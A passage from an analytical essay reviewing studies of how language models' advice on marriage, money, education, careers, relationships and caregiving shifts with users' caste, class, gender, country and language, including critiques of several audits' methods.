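Wording also matters because an AI could express the same prediction in different ways. "Your parents may refuse to accept her because she is Dalit" makes clear who holds the prejudice, while "You two have low compatibility" attributes the problem to the couple.

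Leaving caste out of the answer would be a mistake, because an assistant that avoids the subject can't help a couple plan for the danger they face. Naik and colleagues propose that developers treat caste as a protected attribute and stop models from using it to rank or exclude people. They reject both suppressing the subject completely and simply personalising answers to whatever caste preference a user has.

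That proposal makes most sense for matchmaking sites, where a score may decide the order in which profiles appear. Users can't tell from the order that it reflects other people's prejudice. The engineer's colleague would appear on page twelve of his search results, and he would never have the chance to ask about her. She would lose out in the same way with every upper-caste man on the site, although she hadn't asked for advice. In a conversation, the assistant can explain a forecast and ask what the user wants.

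### Assumptions about money

In financial advice, a caste label can also change what a model assumes a person owns. For *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model far behind current ones. Each prompt described an imaginary Indian man or woman by some combination of age, education, employment, caste and place, and asked for financial advice. The profiles included no financial details, so GPT-4o had to estimate each person's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after the person followed the advice.

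In the set of profiles that mentioned neither caste nor district, men ended up with 46.8% more "total resources" (Mahajan's term for the sum of wealth, income and savings) than otherwise identical women, or about 386,900 rupees compared with 263,600.

Most of the 46.8% gap comes from GPT-4o's assumption that the men started with about 99,300 rupees more than the women, which is four-fifths of the final difference of 123,300 rupees. The advice itself was projected to add about 122,200 rupees for men and 98,200 for women, a benefit about 24% larger for men.

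Men in India do own more than women on average, and Mahajan notes that the estimates broadly follow patterns in Indian surveys. But here too, an assistant could ask the user instead of relying on an average.

When the prompts named one of 777 districts, the final gap fell from 46.8% to 7.9%. Age is a simpler explanation for this drop than Mahajan's conclusion that, without a location, the model relies more on gender to judge how much money someone has. Everyone in the district test was 25, while ages in the first set ranged from 18 to 70, and the gap depended heavily on age. Without districts, it was 48.7% for 70-year-olds but only 3.6% for 25-year-olds. Among 25-year-olds, the gap was no smaller when the prompt named a district, but the first set had only 54 pairs of that age, too few to conclude that naming a district made it larger.

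Caste labels also produced large gaps in final resources. Compared with General profiles, they were 72,600 rupees lower for Other Backward Classes, 114,000 lower for Scheduled Castes and 113,100 lower for Scheduled Tribes, the official category for many Indigenous communities. The average across all profiles in this test was about 248,000 rupees. Again, more than three-quarters of each gap came from what GPT-4o assumed the person already had.

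Profiles that didn't mention caste got almost the same estimates as General ones. Similarly, models in the Italian degree audit treated a student of unstated gender more like a man. Users who don't state their caste or gender therefore get answers closer to those for the more privileged group. A Dalit user who mentions caste may get a different answer.

Caste also changed the content of the advice. Terms for government schemes appeared in 34% of answers to General profiles, 71% of answers to Scheduled Caste profiles and 74% of answers to Scheduled Tribe profiles. Some of this may be useful, since India reserves certain benefits for these groups. However, Mahajan's search terms included programmes open to other castes, such as basic bank accounts and small-business loans, which a General-caste user with little money could also have used.

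### Different products for women and men

Mahajan gives many examples of GPT-4o suggesting different products or plans to a woman and a man with the same profile. In one pair, it recommended monthly mutual fund investments to the man and a recurring deposit or a post office savings scheme to the woman. In another, it suggested an emergency fund covering six months of expenses for him and three for her. It also suggested that men learn coding or network on LinkedIn, while it suggested tailoring, handicrafts and local self-help groups to women.

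A recurring deposit is safe and may suit someone who can't afford a loss, but over several decades it will usually grow more slowly than shares. As with the negotiation lists, a woman could follow sensible advice and still end up with less money.

Printed examples can be unrepresentative, so the counts matter more. In the district test, which had 11,655 answers for each sex, terms for risky assets such as shares appeared in 42.9% of answers to men and 33.5% of answers to women. Terms such as "husband", "parents" and "dependents" appeared in 8.9% of answers to women and 1.9% of answers to men. These differences are clear but much smaller than the examples suggest. Nearly all answers to both sexes mentioned some kind of investment.

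Mahajan also used an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, to look for bias in each pair. In the first set of profiles, it found bias in between 94% and 98% of pairs in every group by education, employment and location. A human review of 200 cases matched the judge's verdicts 97% of the time, but a reviewer who called every pair biased would have agreed with the judge nearly as often. A more informative check would have included pairs of answers written for the same man, to measure how often the judge found gender bias where there could be none.

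The text similarity measure has the same problem. Mahajan counted the words in each answer, gave more weight to unusual ones, and compared the results for each male–female pair. A score of 1 means both answers use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 means they share none. The average was 0.44, which Mahajan calls low.

We can learn almost nothing about gender from that number alone, because GPT-4o can answer the same question differently each time, and two answers can give the same advice in different words. Mahajan sent each prompt only once, so the dataset has no baseline. If two answers to the same man also scored about 0.44, changing his sex would have made no measurable difference to the wording, whereas a score of 0.80 would mean it had made a large one. Sending a few hundred of the prompts twice would provide this baseline.

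### Jobs and life stories

Other tests have found caste stereotypes in the jobs that models assign to people. *DECASTE* (Vijayaraghavan, Vosoughi and colleagues, 2025) asked nine older models to divide a list of words between two Indian names with surnames linked to different castes. In one example, the list included "scientist", "dentist", "construction worker" and "manual scavenger", a person who removes human waste by hand. The model gave the professional jobs to Usha Bansal and the manual ones to Pinki Ahirwar.

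The bias score is twice the share of words that matched the stereotype, minus one, so an even split scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.72 when one name came from a dominant caste and the other from a Shudra or Dalit caste, so 86% of its choices followed the stereotype. It scored 0.36 when both names came from dominant castes.

A second test named the castes and asked the model to divide up work, such as organising a festival and sweeping up afterwards. GPT-4o scored 0.74, while two Llama 2 models avoided the task. Both tests forced a choice between two people, which a request for career advice doesn't do. They show that the association exists, but not how often it affects advice.

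*How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), a small, informal test by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, found some of the same associations in more recent chatbots. None of the three it tested (Grok, Gemini and Claude) gave a Dalit surname to the most intelligent engineer in an office or the head of a research lab. For a worker doing manual scavenging, which India has outlawed, Gemini and Claude gave names with no obvious link to Dalits, but Grok chose "Ramesh Valmiki". Valmiki is a surname from communities long forced into sanitation work.

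The test also included requests to polish professional biographies. Gemini removed the word "Dalit" from the introduction of a man who had called himself a Dalit researcher. Claude kept the word in one biography and dropped it from another, while Grok usually kept it. Someone who states their caste in a biography has probably done so on purpose, and an assistant that deletes it treats that identity as an embarrassment.

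Gemini also wrote two success stories about Indian entrepreneurs. For the Dalit surname Kamble, it described the founder of a sustainable packaging company that creates leadership opportunities for marginalised women. For the upper-caste surname Sharma, it described the founder of a venture-funded health technology company who has appeared on several "30 Under 30" lists. Both women succeed, so a test only for insults or menial jobs would have missed the difference. This is only one pair of stories, but if the difference carries over to advice, a Dalit founder who asks for help with a business plan may get more suggestions about serving her community and fewer about raising capital.

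## Class background in advice about education

People often express class expectations to students as practical advice. A cleaner's daughter who wants to become a doctor may hear that medicine takes many years, that the fees are high, and that a nursing course at the local college would be a realistic start. All of this may be true, but if the speaker wouldn't say it to a surgeon's daughter with the same marks, the advice is based on a role expectation.

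This kind of advice is hard to recognise because it sounds considerate. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) reviews research in which teachers, especially White teachers, praised minority students too much and held back serious criticism for fear of appearing racist. That research concerns race, but an adviser who wants to spare a poorer student disappointment could similarly leave out the most demanding options, and the student would feel encouraged without knowing what was missing.

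Some students already let AI narrow their choices. In EAB's *Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search* (2026), a survey of more than 5,000 US students, 46% said they used AI tools in their search, and 18% had dropped a college because of AI-generated search results.

Aiming too low can hurt students. Chalkbeat's *Chicago students who enrolled in ‘safety’ colleges* (2023) reports that most of the city's 2018 public school graduates who went to college chose one below their academic level, and that students at "safety" colleges were more likely to drop out. The colleges may not be the cause, since a lack of money could lead a student both to choose a safety college and to leave it.

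### How models rate students from poorer families

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz et al., 2026) tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and two from DeepSeek. The researchers told each model to act as a school counsellor with 15 years of experience, read a short description of a student and answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. They converted each answer to a score from 1 to 4. On one question about college, 1 meant going straight to work and 4 meant a good university.

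The researchers wrote 900 descriptions and made 15 versions of each, changing only how the student was described, such as "a student", "a low-income student" or "an affluent student". They asked three questions for each description and collected 243,000 answers in total.

The shortest descriptions contained only the label and the reason for the assessment. Compared with "a student", a low-income student scored 0.59 points lower in graduation planning and 0.42 lower in college counselling. An affluent student scored 0.39 points higher in graduation planning and 0.47 higher in college counselling. The gaps between affluent and low-income students were therefore 0.98 and 0.89 points respectively, or about a third of the scale's range. Working-class students scored much like low-income ones.

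Part of this could be accurate forecasting. The American Economic Association's *Navigating the college choice process* (2025) reports that about one in ten US students from low-income families earns a bachelor's degree by age 25, compared with roughly half of those from high-income families. But the gap persists among students of similar academic ability, so it is a poor reason to score a low-income student lower on potential, which was one of the questions in both settings.

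Advice also affects how students do, so a discouraging forecast can help bring about the outcome it predicts, as with inter-caste marriage. The same article describes research by Andrew Barr and Benjamin Castleman, who found that intensive advising can close much of the gap by helping low-income students choose better colleges.

The models relied much less on class when given more information about the student. Across the social class labels, the average shift in either direction was 0.31 points with the shortest descriptions and 0.08 when the description gave average marks and an attendance record. Vague praise, such as calling the student hardworking, was a poor substitute for marks. When a student described this way had a problem at school, the models' responses attributed it to lack of effort more if the student was labelled working-class than if there was no label. When the description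 included average marks, the responses were more sympathetic to working-class students than to the unlabelled one.

Adding average marks to the description didn't remove the labels' effect in every model. DeepSeek Reasoner's ratings still favoured labelled students by an average of 0.29 points. Grok had the widest gap between rich and poor, while GPT-5.2 showed a significant overall shift for only one of the 14 labels, "working-class".

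"First-generation" students, by contrast, were rated slightly higher than the unlabelled student overall, and 0.42 points higher when the model was preparing for a meeting with parents and had no other information. Adamczyk and colleagues take this to mean that the models associated the label with more involved families. They classify the label as indicating an immigrant background, but in US schools "first-generation student" usually means the first in a family to go to college. Many such students have little money, so on that reading the models responded in opposite ways to two labels that often describe similar students. One possible reason is that "first-generation" suggests upward mobility, while "low-income" mentions only a lack of money.

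### University lists for rich and poor applicants

*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested advice given to students, whereas the counselling study asked for ratings of a student. The simulated users were final-year undergraduates who gave their gender, nationality and a "high-class", "moderate-class" or "low-class" financial background. Each asked for three universities offering master's programmes where they had "a good chance of acceptance". The researchers sent the requests to small versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, which are far weaker than today's leading assistants.

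Besides steering women and men towards different subjects, the models recommended less prestigious universities to poorer applicants. The reputation score below is based on the QS world rankings. The top university scores 1, and universities that are unranked or ranked 1,200th or lower score 0.

| Model | High-class | Moderate-class | Low-class | Drop from high to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.964 | 0.670 | 0.573 | 41% |
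| Gemma | 0.654 | 0.571 | 0.551 | 16% |
| Llama | 0.904 | 0.846 | 0.793 | 12% |

A university with Mistral's average score for high-class applicants would rank about 44th in the world, compared with about 514th for low-class applicants. This 41% drop in score is by far the largest among the three models, so it shouldn't be treated as typical of models in general.

Shailya and colleagues call this "digital gatekeeping" and point out that the models filtered out top universities although many offer scholarships. The models might have left these universities out because of what they would cost the student, but the request was about the chance of acceptance and didn't mention cost. It didn't mention marks either, so the models had no academic reason to treat the applicants differently.

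The study can't show whether the lower-ranked universities were cheaper, because its measure of accessibility uses the distance between capital cities and ignores fees. The accessibility scores are also hard to interpret, because one of the published averages is lower than the formula allows for any two places on Earth. When the request mentioned only financial background, Gemma most often suggested Oxford to high-class applicants and Boston University to low-class ones. Boston University is private and charges high fees, so a wish to save money is a weak explanation for that choice.

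### Simpler explanations for poorer students

Class can also affect how an assistant teaches. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked four models to explain mathematics and science problems to students in India and the United States. The prompts described each student's income, gender, college, disability and other characteristics, but not how well the student was doing.

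The researchers measured each explanation with three readability formulas, which use the length of words and sentences to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. On problems from India's engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged grade 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones. For American students, the averages were 11.23 and 10.62. These gaps are about half a school year. All four models showed a significant income effect in at least one test. Caste labels had no reliable effect of their own, though they did in the marriage and money audits.

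The paper's largest gap, 2.55 grade levels, is between the most privileged students and those with several disadvantages at once, so it doesn't measure the effect of income alone. Even at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), which admit students through a very competitive exam, low- and middle-income students from oppressed castes received explanations about 0.9 grade levels simpler than high-income students from privileged castes did.

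A clear explanation in short sentences may teach more than a dense one, and Gupta and colleagues make no claim about which level of complexity is best. But a simpler explanation can leave out something the student needs. In one of their examples, Qwen had the same length limit when it explained an electric circuit to a high-income IIT student and to a disabled, low-income student from a rural area. It used up the second student's limit on basic concepts and stopped before the answer. Both explanations also made the same mistake about the capacitor's voltage, so the harder wording didn't make the first one more accurate.

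If an AI gives a student an easier explanation without being asked, she may not realise that the exam demands more, and may later take a poor result as proof that she aimed too high. Students who want an easier explanation can ask for one.

### Why models may favour poorer applicants for admission

Models can also favour poorer students. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models as admissions officers at 60 selective US colleges. The models read 30,000 invented applications with marks, test scores, activities and signs of family background, and replied "admit" or "reject". Llama rejected nearly everyone, so the main results come from Qwen, Mistral and Gemma.

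US colleges charge an application fee but waive it for students with little money. Applicants eligible for a waiver had between 1.86 and 5.87 times the odds of admission, depending on the model, after accounting for academic performance. If an ineligible applicant had a 20% chance, a comparable eligible applicant would have a 32% to 59% chance. The models also favoured applicants who would be the first in their family to attend college.

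Academic performance mattered a great deal, but it didn't cancel out the preference for poorer applicants. When Nghiem and colleagues gave Gemma the acceptance rates of the most selective colleges, it admitted 27% of the poorest applicants in the top academic fifth, but fewer than 7% of the richest applicants in that fifth. When the models had to explain their decisions, they often cited hardship to justify admitting someone with weak marks, and sometimes criticised better-off applicants for having faced none.

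A model could admit a poor student to a university that it would not have suggested to her because, as in the hiring tests, judging an applicant and advising one involve different questions. An admissions officer asks whether the applicant deserves a place. She has already earned her marks, and they are more impressive if she had less help. US guidance on "holistic review" encourages colleges to consider an applicant's circumstances for this reason. An adviser asks what is likely to happen next, so poverty looks like an obstacle the student has yet to overcome.

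The amount of information probably matters too. The admissions models saw a full academic record, while the largest gaps in the counselling study appeared when the models were given almost no information. The counselling models were also judging a student rather than speaking to her, yet they favoured affluent students, so judging doesn't always favour poorer ones. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by putting both questions to the same model about the same student.

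Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* that researchers should test how models treat the user as well as how they judge other people. They sent requests in Spanish that began with Chilean names associated with high or low social status. When giving advice about employment, GPT-4o mini hedged more and used more words like "exceptional" with users who had low-status names, and it discussed networks more with users who had high-status names. An LLM judge also rated the advice to users with high-status names as slightly more helpful.

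This pattern fits the worry about kind but less useful advice, though it didn't hold for every model. An older Qwen model used a more positive tone with low-status users, the reverse of GPT-4o mini, and a newer Qwen model showed no significant difference in tone. The researchers tested job advice rather than college advice, and most differences outside employment were small.

### A strong student with little money

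Suppose a student in Ohio has nearly perfect grades and wants to study engineering. Her mother cleans offices, and the family lives on $35,000 a year. The student gives an AI assistant these details and asks where to apply. It congratulates her on her hard work and recommends the community college ten minutes away, where she can save money and "build confidence" before deciding whether to pursue a full degree.

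Her family's budget is a good reason to change some of the advice. The assistant should tell her how to get application fees waived and when each college's financial aid forms are due. It should count flights home as part of the cost and suggest at least one college she could certainly afford. It should also warn her about binding early applications, which commit her to a college before she can compare aid offers. *OpenAI launches college planner in ChatGPT for Teens* (Revell, 2026) describes a feature that already tracks deadlines, aid steps, scholarships and fee waivers.

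The assistant should also compare what she would pay at each college after grants. Suppose a famous university charges $85,000 a year, including housing, and offers her $80,000 in grants, while a nearby public university charges $24,000 and offers $10,000. She would pay $5,000 a year at the famous university and $14,000 at the public one. Real offers vary widely, and many colleges don't meet a poor student's full need, so she should check each college's cost calculator before ruling any out.

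Her budget is no reason to doubt that she can handle the work or to suggest an easier subject. The phrase "build confidence" is a bad sign because it assumes she lacks confidence, and nothing she wrote suggested that. The assistant added the assumption, which makes it an inferred role.

Ignoring money would also be a mistake. *Decision and Support Mechanisms under Platform Information Overload* (Dai and Liu, 2026) simulated 90 Chinese college applicants with a language model. After a parent and a teacher had given advice, 77% of the low-income applicants won a place, compared with all of the high-income ones. The low-income applicants' parents had asked for cheap colleges close to home, and applicants with low scores could get into few of them.

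A simulated mentor then advised each applicant using only exam results and past admissions data. The share of low-income applicants admitted rose from 80% just before this advice to 97% after it, but the average tuition of those admitted rose from 6,111 to 7,903 yuan a year. The share admitted to a programme that included a subject they wanted fell from 92% to 66%. One applicant refused to list the private colleges because her family couldn't afford them. With only 30 simulated people in each income group, the percentages are weak evidence about real families, but the simulation does show how advice aimed only at admission can leave a student with a place she can't afford.

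One way to tell whether money justifies a change in the advice is to remove the money problem and leave everything else alone. A tester could send the Ohio student's request many times in each of three versions:

- Her family is wealthy.
- Her family lives on $35,000 a year.
- Her family lives on $35,000 a year, but a local fund pays all college costs for every student in her town.

The fund has to cover everyone, because a scholarship for high marks would also signal that she is talented. Cost explains the difference in the second list if the third is as ambitious as the first. If the third list is still less ambitious, the model has either lowered its estimate of her ability or assumed that she wants less.

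The assistant should also state her academic chances separately from the cost. Her marks are the same in all three versions, so those chances should be the same too. Some colleges consider whether an applicant can pay, but the assistant can tell her that this is the college's policy, so she doesn't mistake it for a judgement of her ability.

The same reasoning helps with the earlier studies. The university lists are ambiguous because the models may have been accounting for costs that the prompt didn't mention. The counselling scores are harder to justify where they measure potential, which doesn't depend on money. Giving low-income students simpler explanations can't be justified on financial grounds, since harder ones cost no more to read.

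## What assistants say when a user describes the family's expectations

An assistant learns much more from a user's account of what her family expects than from her first name, because the account usually also shows how she feels about it. The newly married woman's dilemma is one of ten in the audit by Jeripity Venkata, and almost all of them include such an account. The audit covered users in ten countries and produced 840 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

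In the marriage dilemma, the husband says that a working wife creates tension in the family. In another dilemma, the user's family has found an educated, well-off match and started making plans, although the user feels no connection to the match. The relatives reply that feelings grow after commitment. The eldest child with the job offer abroad has younger siblings who can't support their ageing parents alone. Every dilemma ends with "What should I do?"

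Some of these users resist the role more than others. The wife says she doesn't want to give up her career, while the eldest child never says whether he or she wants to go. None of the ten users accepts what others expect, so the audit can't show how the models would answer a wife who wants to stay at home.

One of the two grading models also scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how strongly it stressed personal autonomy. The averages were 4.64 for GPT-5.4, 4.62 for Claude and 4.37 for Gemini. The answers nearly always presented the decision as the user's own. This may be partly because the assistants were agreeing with users who had already shown which way they leaned.

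The same grader scored the answers for family orientation, but that result is unusable because the grader's instructions defined 1 as strongly collectivist and 5 as strongly individualist without explaining how this applied to family. The average of 2.77 could mean that the answers gave family slightly more or slightly less weight than a balanced answer would, and Jeripity Venkata describes it both ways. This ambiguity does not change what a high autonomy score means.

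### A faulty comparison with local opinion

The audit's main conclusion is that the models' advice is more individualist than people in the users' own countries, by 0.76 points on average. Jeripity Venkata matched each dilemma to a question in Wave 7 of the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, and used the national average, converted to a scale from 1 to 5, as the local standard.

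Four of the five questions are the wrong ones, as the official questionnaire of the World Values Survey shows:

| Item | Label in the audit | Subject in the questionnaire | Dilemmas compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Choosing a career against parents' wishes, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | Leaving a career after marriage |
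| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good | Arranged match, unhappy marriage |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | Eldest child abroad, reporting a relative |
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion | Seeing a therapist, religious event or career |

The released data use the same numbering. In the US file (World Values Survey, 2024), Q71 is confidence in the government, and in the German file (World Values Survey, 2023), Q75 is confidence in universities.

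The figures suggest that Jeripity Venkata probably used the wrong data, rather than using the right data and misprinting the question numbers. On the item labelled "gender roles", Nigeria scores as more individualist than Germany (2.40 against 2.09), and on the item labelled "divorce", India scores as more individualist than the United States (2.39 against 2.10). Both results would be very strange for questions about working wives and divorce. India also gets the lowest possible score for "gender roles", 1.00. If that item measures confidence in universities, the score reflects how far Indians trust their universities, not whether they want wives to work.

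The audit's check on the matching couldn't have caught this error. GPT-4o independently assigned the dilemmas to the five survey dimensions and mostly agreed with the author. This tests whether "gender roles" is a sensible heading for a dilemma about a wife's career, but not whether Q75 is about gender roles.

The conversion to a five-point scale also looks wrong, which affects even the correctly labelled religion item. Japan scores 5.00 on it, and Jeripity Venkata explains that a 5.00 means the national average reached the end of the answer scale. That would require every Japanese respondent to have called religion "not at all important". The conversion probably stretched the scores between the highest and lowest countries in some group instead. A 5 would then mean "highest in the group" rather than "strongly individualist", and subtracting it from a grader's score would make no sense.

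The comparison therefore does not support the reported gaps between the models' advice and local opinion, or the audit's finding that the models appeared to treat users in Japan as more group-minded than the survey showed them to be. Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japan finding to old stereotypes in the training text. The models may well have absorbed such stereotypes, but this comparison can't establish that they did.

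The questionnaire contains better questions, on whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents (Q38) and whether being a housewife is as fulfilling as working for pay (Q32). A new analysis could use those, although a national average would still be a doubtful standard for advice to one person. Rahman and Salam (2025) designed a test that doesn't need survey answers as a standard. It pairs each of 2,182 dilemmas about clashing cultural values with ten possible responses and examines how models choose between them.

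### More caution at work than at home

The graders' scores for the advice don't depend on the survey, and adding the survey figures back to the published gaps recovers them. For the wife's career, the gap was 1.85 and the survey figures averaged 2.41, so the advice averaged about 4.3. The same sum for other dilemmas gives these results, with higher scores for more individualist advice:

| Dilemma | Average score of the advice |
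|---|---|
| Leaving a career after marriage | 4.3 |
| Arranged match | 4.2 |
| Unhappy marriage with young children | 3.9 |
| Religious event or career opportunity | 3.2 |
| Challenging a manager | 3.1 |

The eldest child's dilemma averaged more than about 3.3, so that advice also leaned towards the individual.

The user asking about a manager is certain that a decision will harm the project, but objecting openly could seriously damage the user's career. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models favour the individual in private life and defer to institutions at work. The advice to this user scored 3.1, more than a point less individualist than the advice to the wife, but that is close to the middle of the scale, so "balanced" describes it better than "deferential". The claim that the models defer more than local people would is also based on the question about confidence in government.

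The difference may depend more on whether there is an obvious compromise than on whether the dilemma involves a workplace. The religious dilemma scored almost the same as the workplace one, although it involves no boss. An employee can raise a concern privately, and someone who misses an annual event can attend the next one, but a compromise is harder to find for a wife deciding whether to resign. With only one dilemma of each kind, the audit can't separate these explanations.

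### Naming a country or writing in another language

The graders knew each user's country, so a comparison within one country is fairer than the earlier one between Indian and German users. Jeripity Venkata sent each dilemma in the user's own language with and without the sentence "I am from [country]," and the graders received the same information about the country both times.

Adding the sentence lowered the average score from 3.94 to 3.74. The drop was largest for Mexico, from 4.05 to 3.52. The average for the Nigerian prompts, which were in English, fell from 4.17 to 3.77. Russia's average hardly changed, and Germany's and Brazil's rose slightly.

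The user's wishes, the relatives' demands and the question were identical in both versions. Naming her country adds nothing about what a Nigerian wife wants, yet the advice to Nigerian users became less individualist on average. A model can therefore infer part of the user's role even when she has described her situation in detail. Here it seems to infer how much weight her family's wishes deserve. The shift is modest, and on average the advice still favoured the individual.

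The effect of language was smaller and less consistent. When the prompt named the country, writing in the user's own language rather than English lowered Claude's scores by 0.14 points and raised Gemini's by 0.14. GPT-5.4's rose by 0.09, which wasn't statistically significant, and the Claude and Gemini results are borderline after correcting for three comparisons. The translations came from Google Translate, which may have changed the prompts' tone.

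*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) found a clearer pattern with many more questions. Won and Hu translated 600 questions from an English-language advice forum into twelve languages. The questions were about work, friends, relationships and family, and eight models answered them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Researchers who want to know how a model advises Korean speakers often ask in English and tell the model to answer as a native Korean speaker, instead of asking in Korean. Won and Hu compared answers given under this persona with answers the models wrote in Korean and the other languages. They also made the models choose between confronting the other person, disengaging, and "redirecting", which includes seeking mediation or a compromise.

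| How the model received the question | Confront | Redirect | Disengage |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| In English, with a native-speaker persona | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| In the other language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

Using another language made confrontation less common, and the persona reproduced only about a third of that change. Answers written with the persona contained more warm and sociable words but were less concrete and gave less help with planning what to say. Machine translation could have caused some of the difference. However, the persona led to more confrontation than the native language did in most of the twelve languages, and keeping only the most faithful translations didn't reverse the difference in any of them.

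If a Korean wife asks in Korean how to respond to her husband's demand, these figures suggest that an assistant is slightly more likely to recommend a mediator to her than to an English speaker. This could help or hurt her, since an aunt might persuade the husband to back down or might join the pressure on the wife to resign. Won and Hu didn't vary the user's family role or test whether native speakers would give similar advice. But their results show that auditors who use English personas could misjudge the advice people receive in their own language.

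### Telling someone what she deserves

An answer can respect a user's autonomy and still give her little help in using it. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compares four small models' answers to 11,565 posts from the Reddit forum r/relationship_advice with the highest-voted substantial comment on each post. The models received only the text of the posts.

Van Nuenen's main measure was a "leave ratio", which counts terms such as "break up", "divorce" and "walk away" as a share of those terms plus terms such as "stay", "compromise" and "communicate". The forum's comments scored 0.58, while the models scored between 0.20 and 0.40.

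The models often identified problems, and they used terms such as "red flag" about as often as forum users did. All four models independently classified 891 posts as describing some kind of harm, but their leave ratio on those posts was only 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the forum.

In one post, a woman's husband monitors her phone, criticises her friendships and times her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter called this controlling, told her she didn't need his permission to live her life, and urged her to plan how to leave. GPT-4.1-nano said it was understandable to feel frustrated, and suggested a conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

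Van Nuenen distinguishes permission to act ("you can leave") from a statement of what someone is entitled to ("you deserve respect"). The forum's comments contained about five phrases that encouraged action for every one that validated feelings or affirmed values. In the models' responses, the ratio was about one to four. This contrast overstates the difference in permission, because the models used sympathetic phrases more than 100 times as often as the forum did. A model could give as much permission as the forum and still have a low ratio. The leave ratio is better evidence, but it is also crude, because "Communicate your decision to leave" would count once on each side.

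The models responded to clearer cases, though less strongly than the forum did. Van Nuenen looked at 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments used language about leaving. Every model's leave ratio was 0.14 to 0.20 higher on these posts than on the full set. Van Nuenen still argues that the models are cautious however clear the case is, because their ratios on these posts ranged from 0.34 to 0.57, compared with 0.87 for the top comments. Part of that gap comes from selecting threads full of advice to leave, which guarantees a high score for the forum.

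Assistants shouldn't treat the forum as a standard. Its voting system rewards certainty, and its members hear only one side of the story. As van Nuenen notes, they can't check whether the poster has the means to leave. A woman with no income may need somewhere to stay before encouragement can help her, and leaving a violent partner without a plan can be dangerous.

Van Nuenen's results are compatible with the high autonomy scores because the two studies measured different things. Suppose an assistant tells the newly married woman that her career matters and the choice is hers, then suggests that she try to see her husband's point of view and keep talking. A grader would probably score this answer high on autonomy. But her husband still expects her to resign, and she now has another conversation to manage. If she gives in because she is tired of arguing, the respectful wording will not have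 changed the outcome.

An assistant would be more useful if it told her that she can keep working while they discuss it. It could then help her decide what to say to him, and ask her whether she has her own money and feels safe at home. The decision about the marriage would still be hers.

Nobody has applied both measures to the same answers, and the leading assistants may be more direct than van Nuenen's models. Jeripity Venkata's summary of the relationship advice in the other audit includes the phrase "you are not obligated to stay", which is close to permission. The models may also be cautious only by default. In a smaller test with 500 posts, asking them to answer like members of the forum closed 38% of the gap in recommendations to leave.

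### Who should care for a parent

The eldest child's dilemma can't show whether birth order affects the advice unless someone sends the same request as a youngest child and compares the answers. The dilemma also doesn't state the user's sex, although many families expect an eldest son to support his parents and his wife to do the daily care.

A search of the research literature found no audit in which a user asks who should look after an ageing parent and only the user's role changes (son, daughter, daughter-in-law or eldest child). *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), one of the closest studies, instead varied the sex of the person receiving care. Models summarised the records of 617 older people in London, each in a male and a female version. Summaries from Meta's Llama 3 showed no differences between the two versions. Those from Google's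 Gemma focused more on health problems for men and played down women's needs more often.

*Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) swapped the mother and father in a dispute over parenting time under Czech family law. When one parent had clinical depression, one model gave each parent half the time, whether the depressed parent was Adam or Eve. This is reassuring about how that model treats divorced parents, but it is weak evidence about adult children, because a model that treats mothers and fathers equally in a legal dispute could still answer as if a daughter will nurse her own mother.

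Carers put difficult questions to AI, and the answers differ from those they get elsewhere. *One Question, Four Voices* (Ni, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 85 questions from an online forum for people looking after relatives with Alzheimer's disease or related dementias. The answers came from other carers, physicians, GPT-4 and CareGPT, a version of GPT-4 that could draw on earlier forum discussions.

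The models' answers were long, formal and highly structured. They scored higher than other carers' answers on politeness and emotional support, and were about as informative as the physicians' answers. Other carers drew more on their own experience and covered a wider range of subjects, including money, legal problems and daily care. Access to the forum discussions hardly changed GPT-4's answers. The set-up explains part of the contrast, because Ni and colleagues told the physicians and models to imagine the carer in their office, while the other carers were replying online. GPT-4 is also much less capable than current models.

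Ni and colleagues didn't vary the carer's place in the family or measure whether the answers challenged it, but the narrower range of subjects could still matter for a daughter who has become her mother's carer by default. Advice on coping with exhaustion may be kind and accurate but based on the assumption that she should be the one coping. An assistant has to treat the care as the family's problem as well as hers to discuss whether her brother could pay for help or take over at weekends.

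Paid help isn't always realistic. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025), a safety test for AI products that support carers, describes a fictional daughter with a household income of $35,000 whose assistant suggests respite care at $30 an hour. Ten hours a week would cost $15,600 a year, almost half of that income. Madad, whose company makes such a product, also lists "you need to set boundaries" as a phrase that can imply that close-knit families are unhealthy. That warning is fair when a daughter wants to care for her mother, but a daughter whose brothers have left all the work to her may need to set a boundary.

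Madad also describes research in which models gave self-described patients and carers 17% more supportive language, but 19% less specific knowledge, than they gave practitioners. This resembles van Nuenen's finding that models often offer sympathy instead of practical direction. The word "carer" is an identity cue, and a user who includes it may get less of the information she needs to do the work or to share it.

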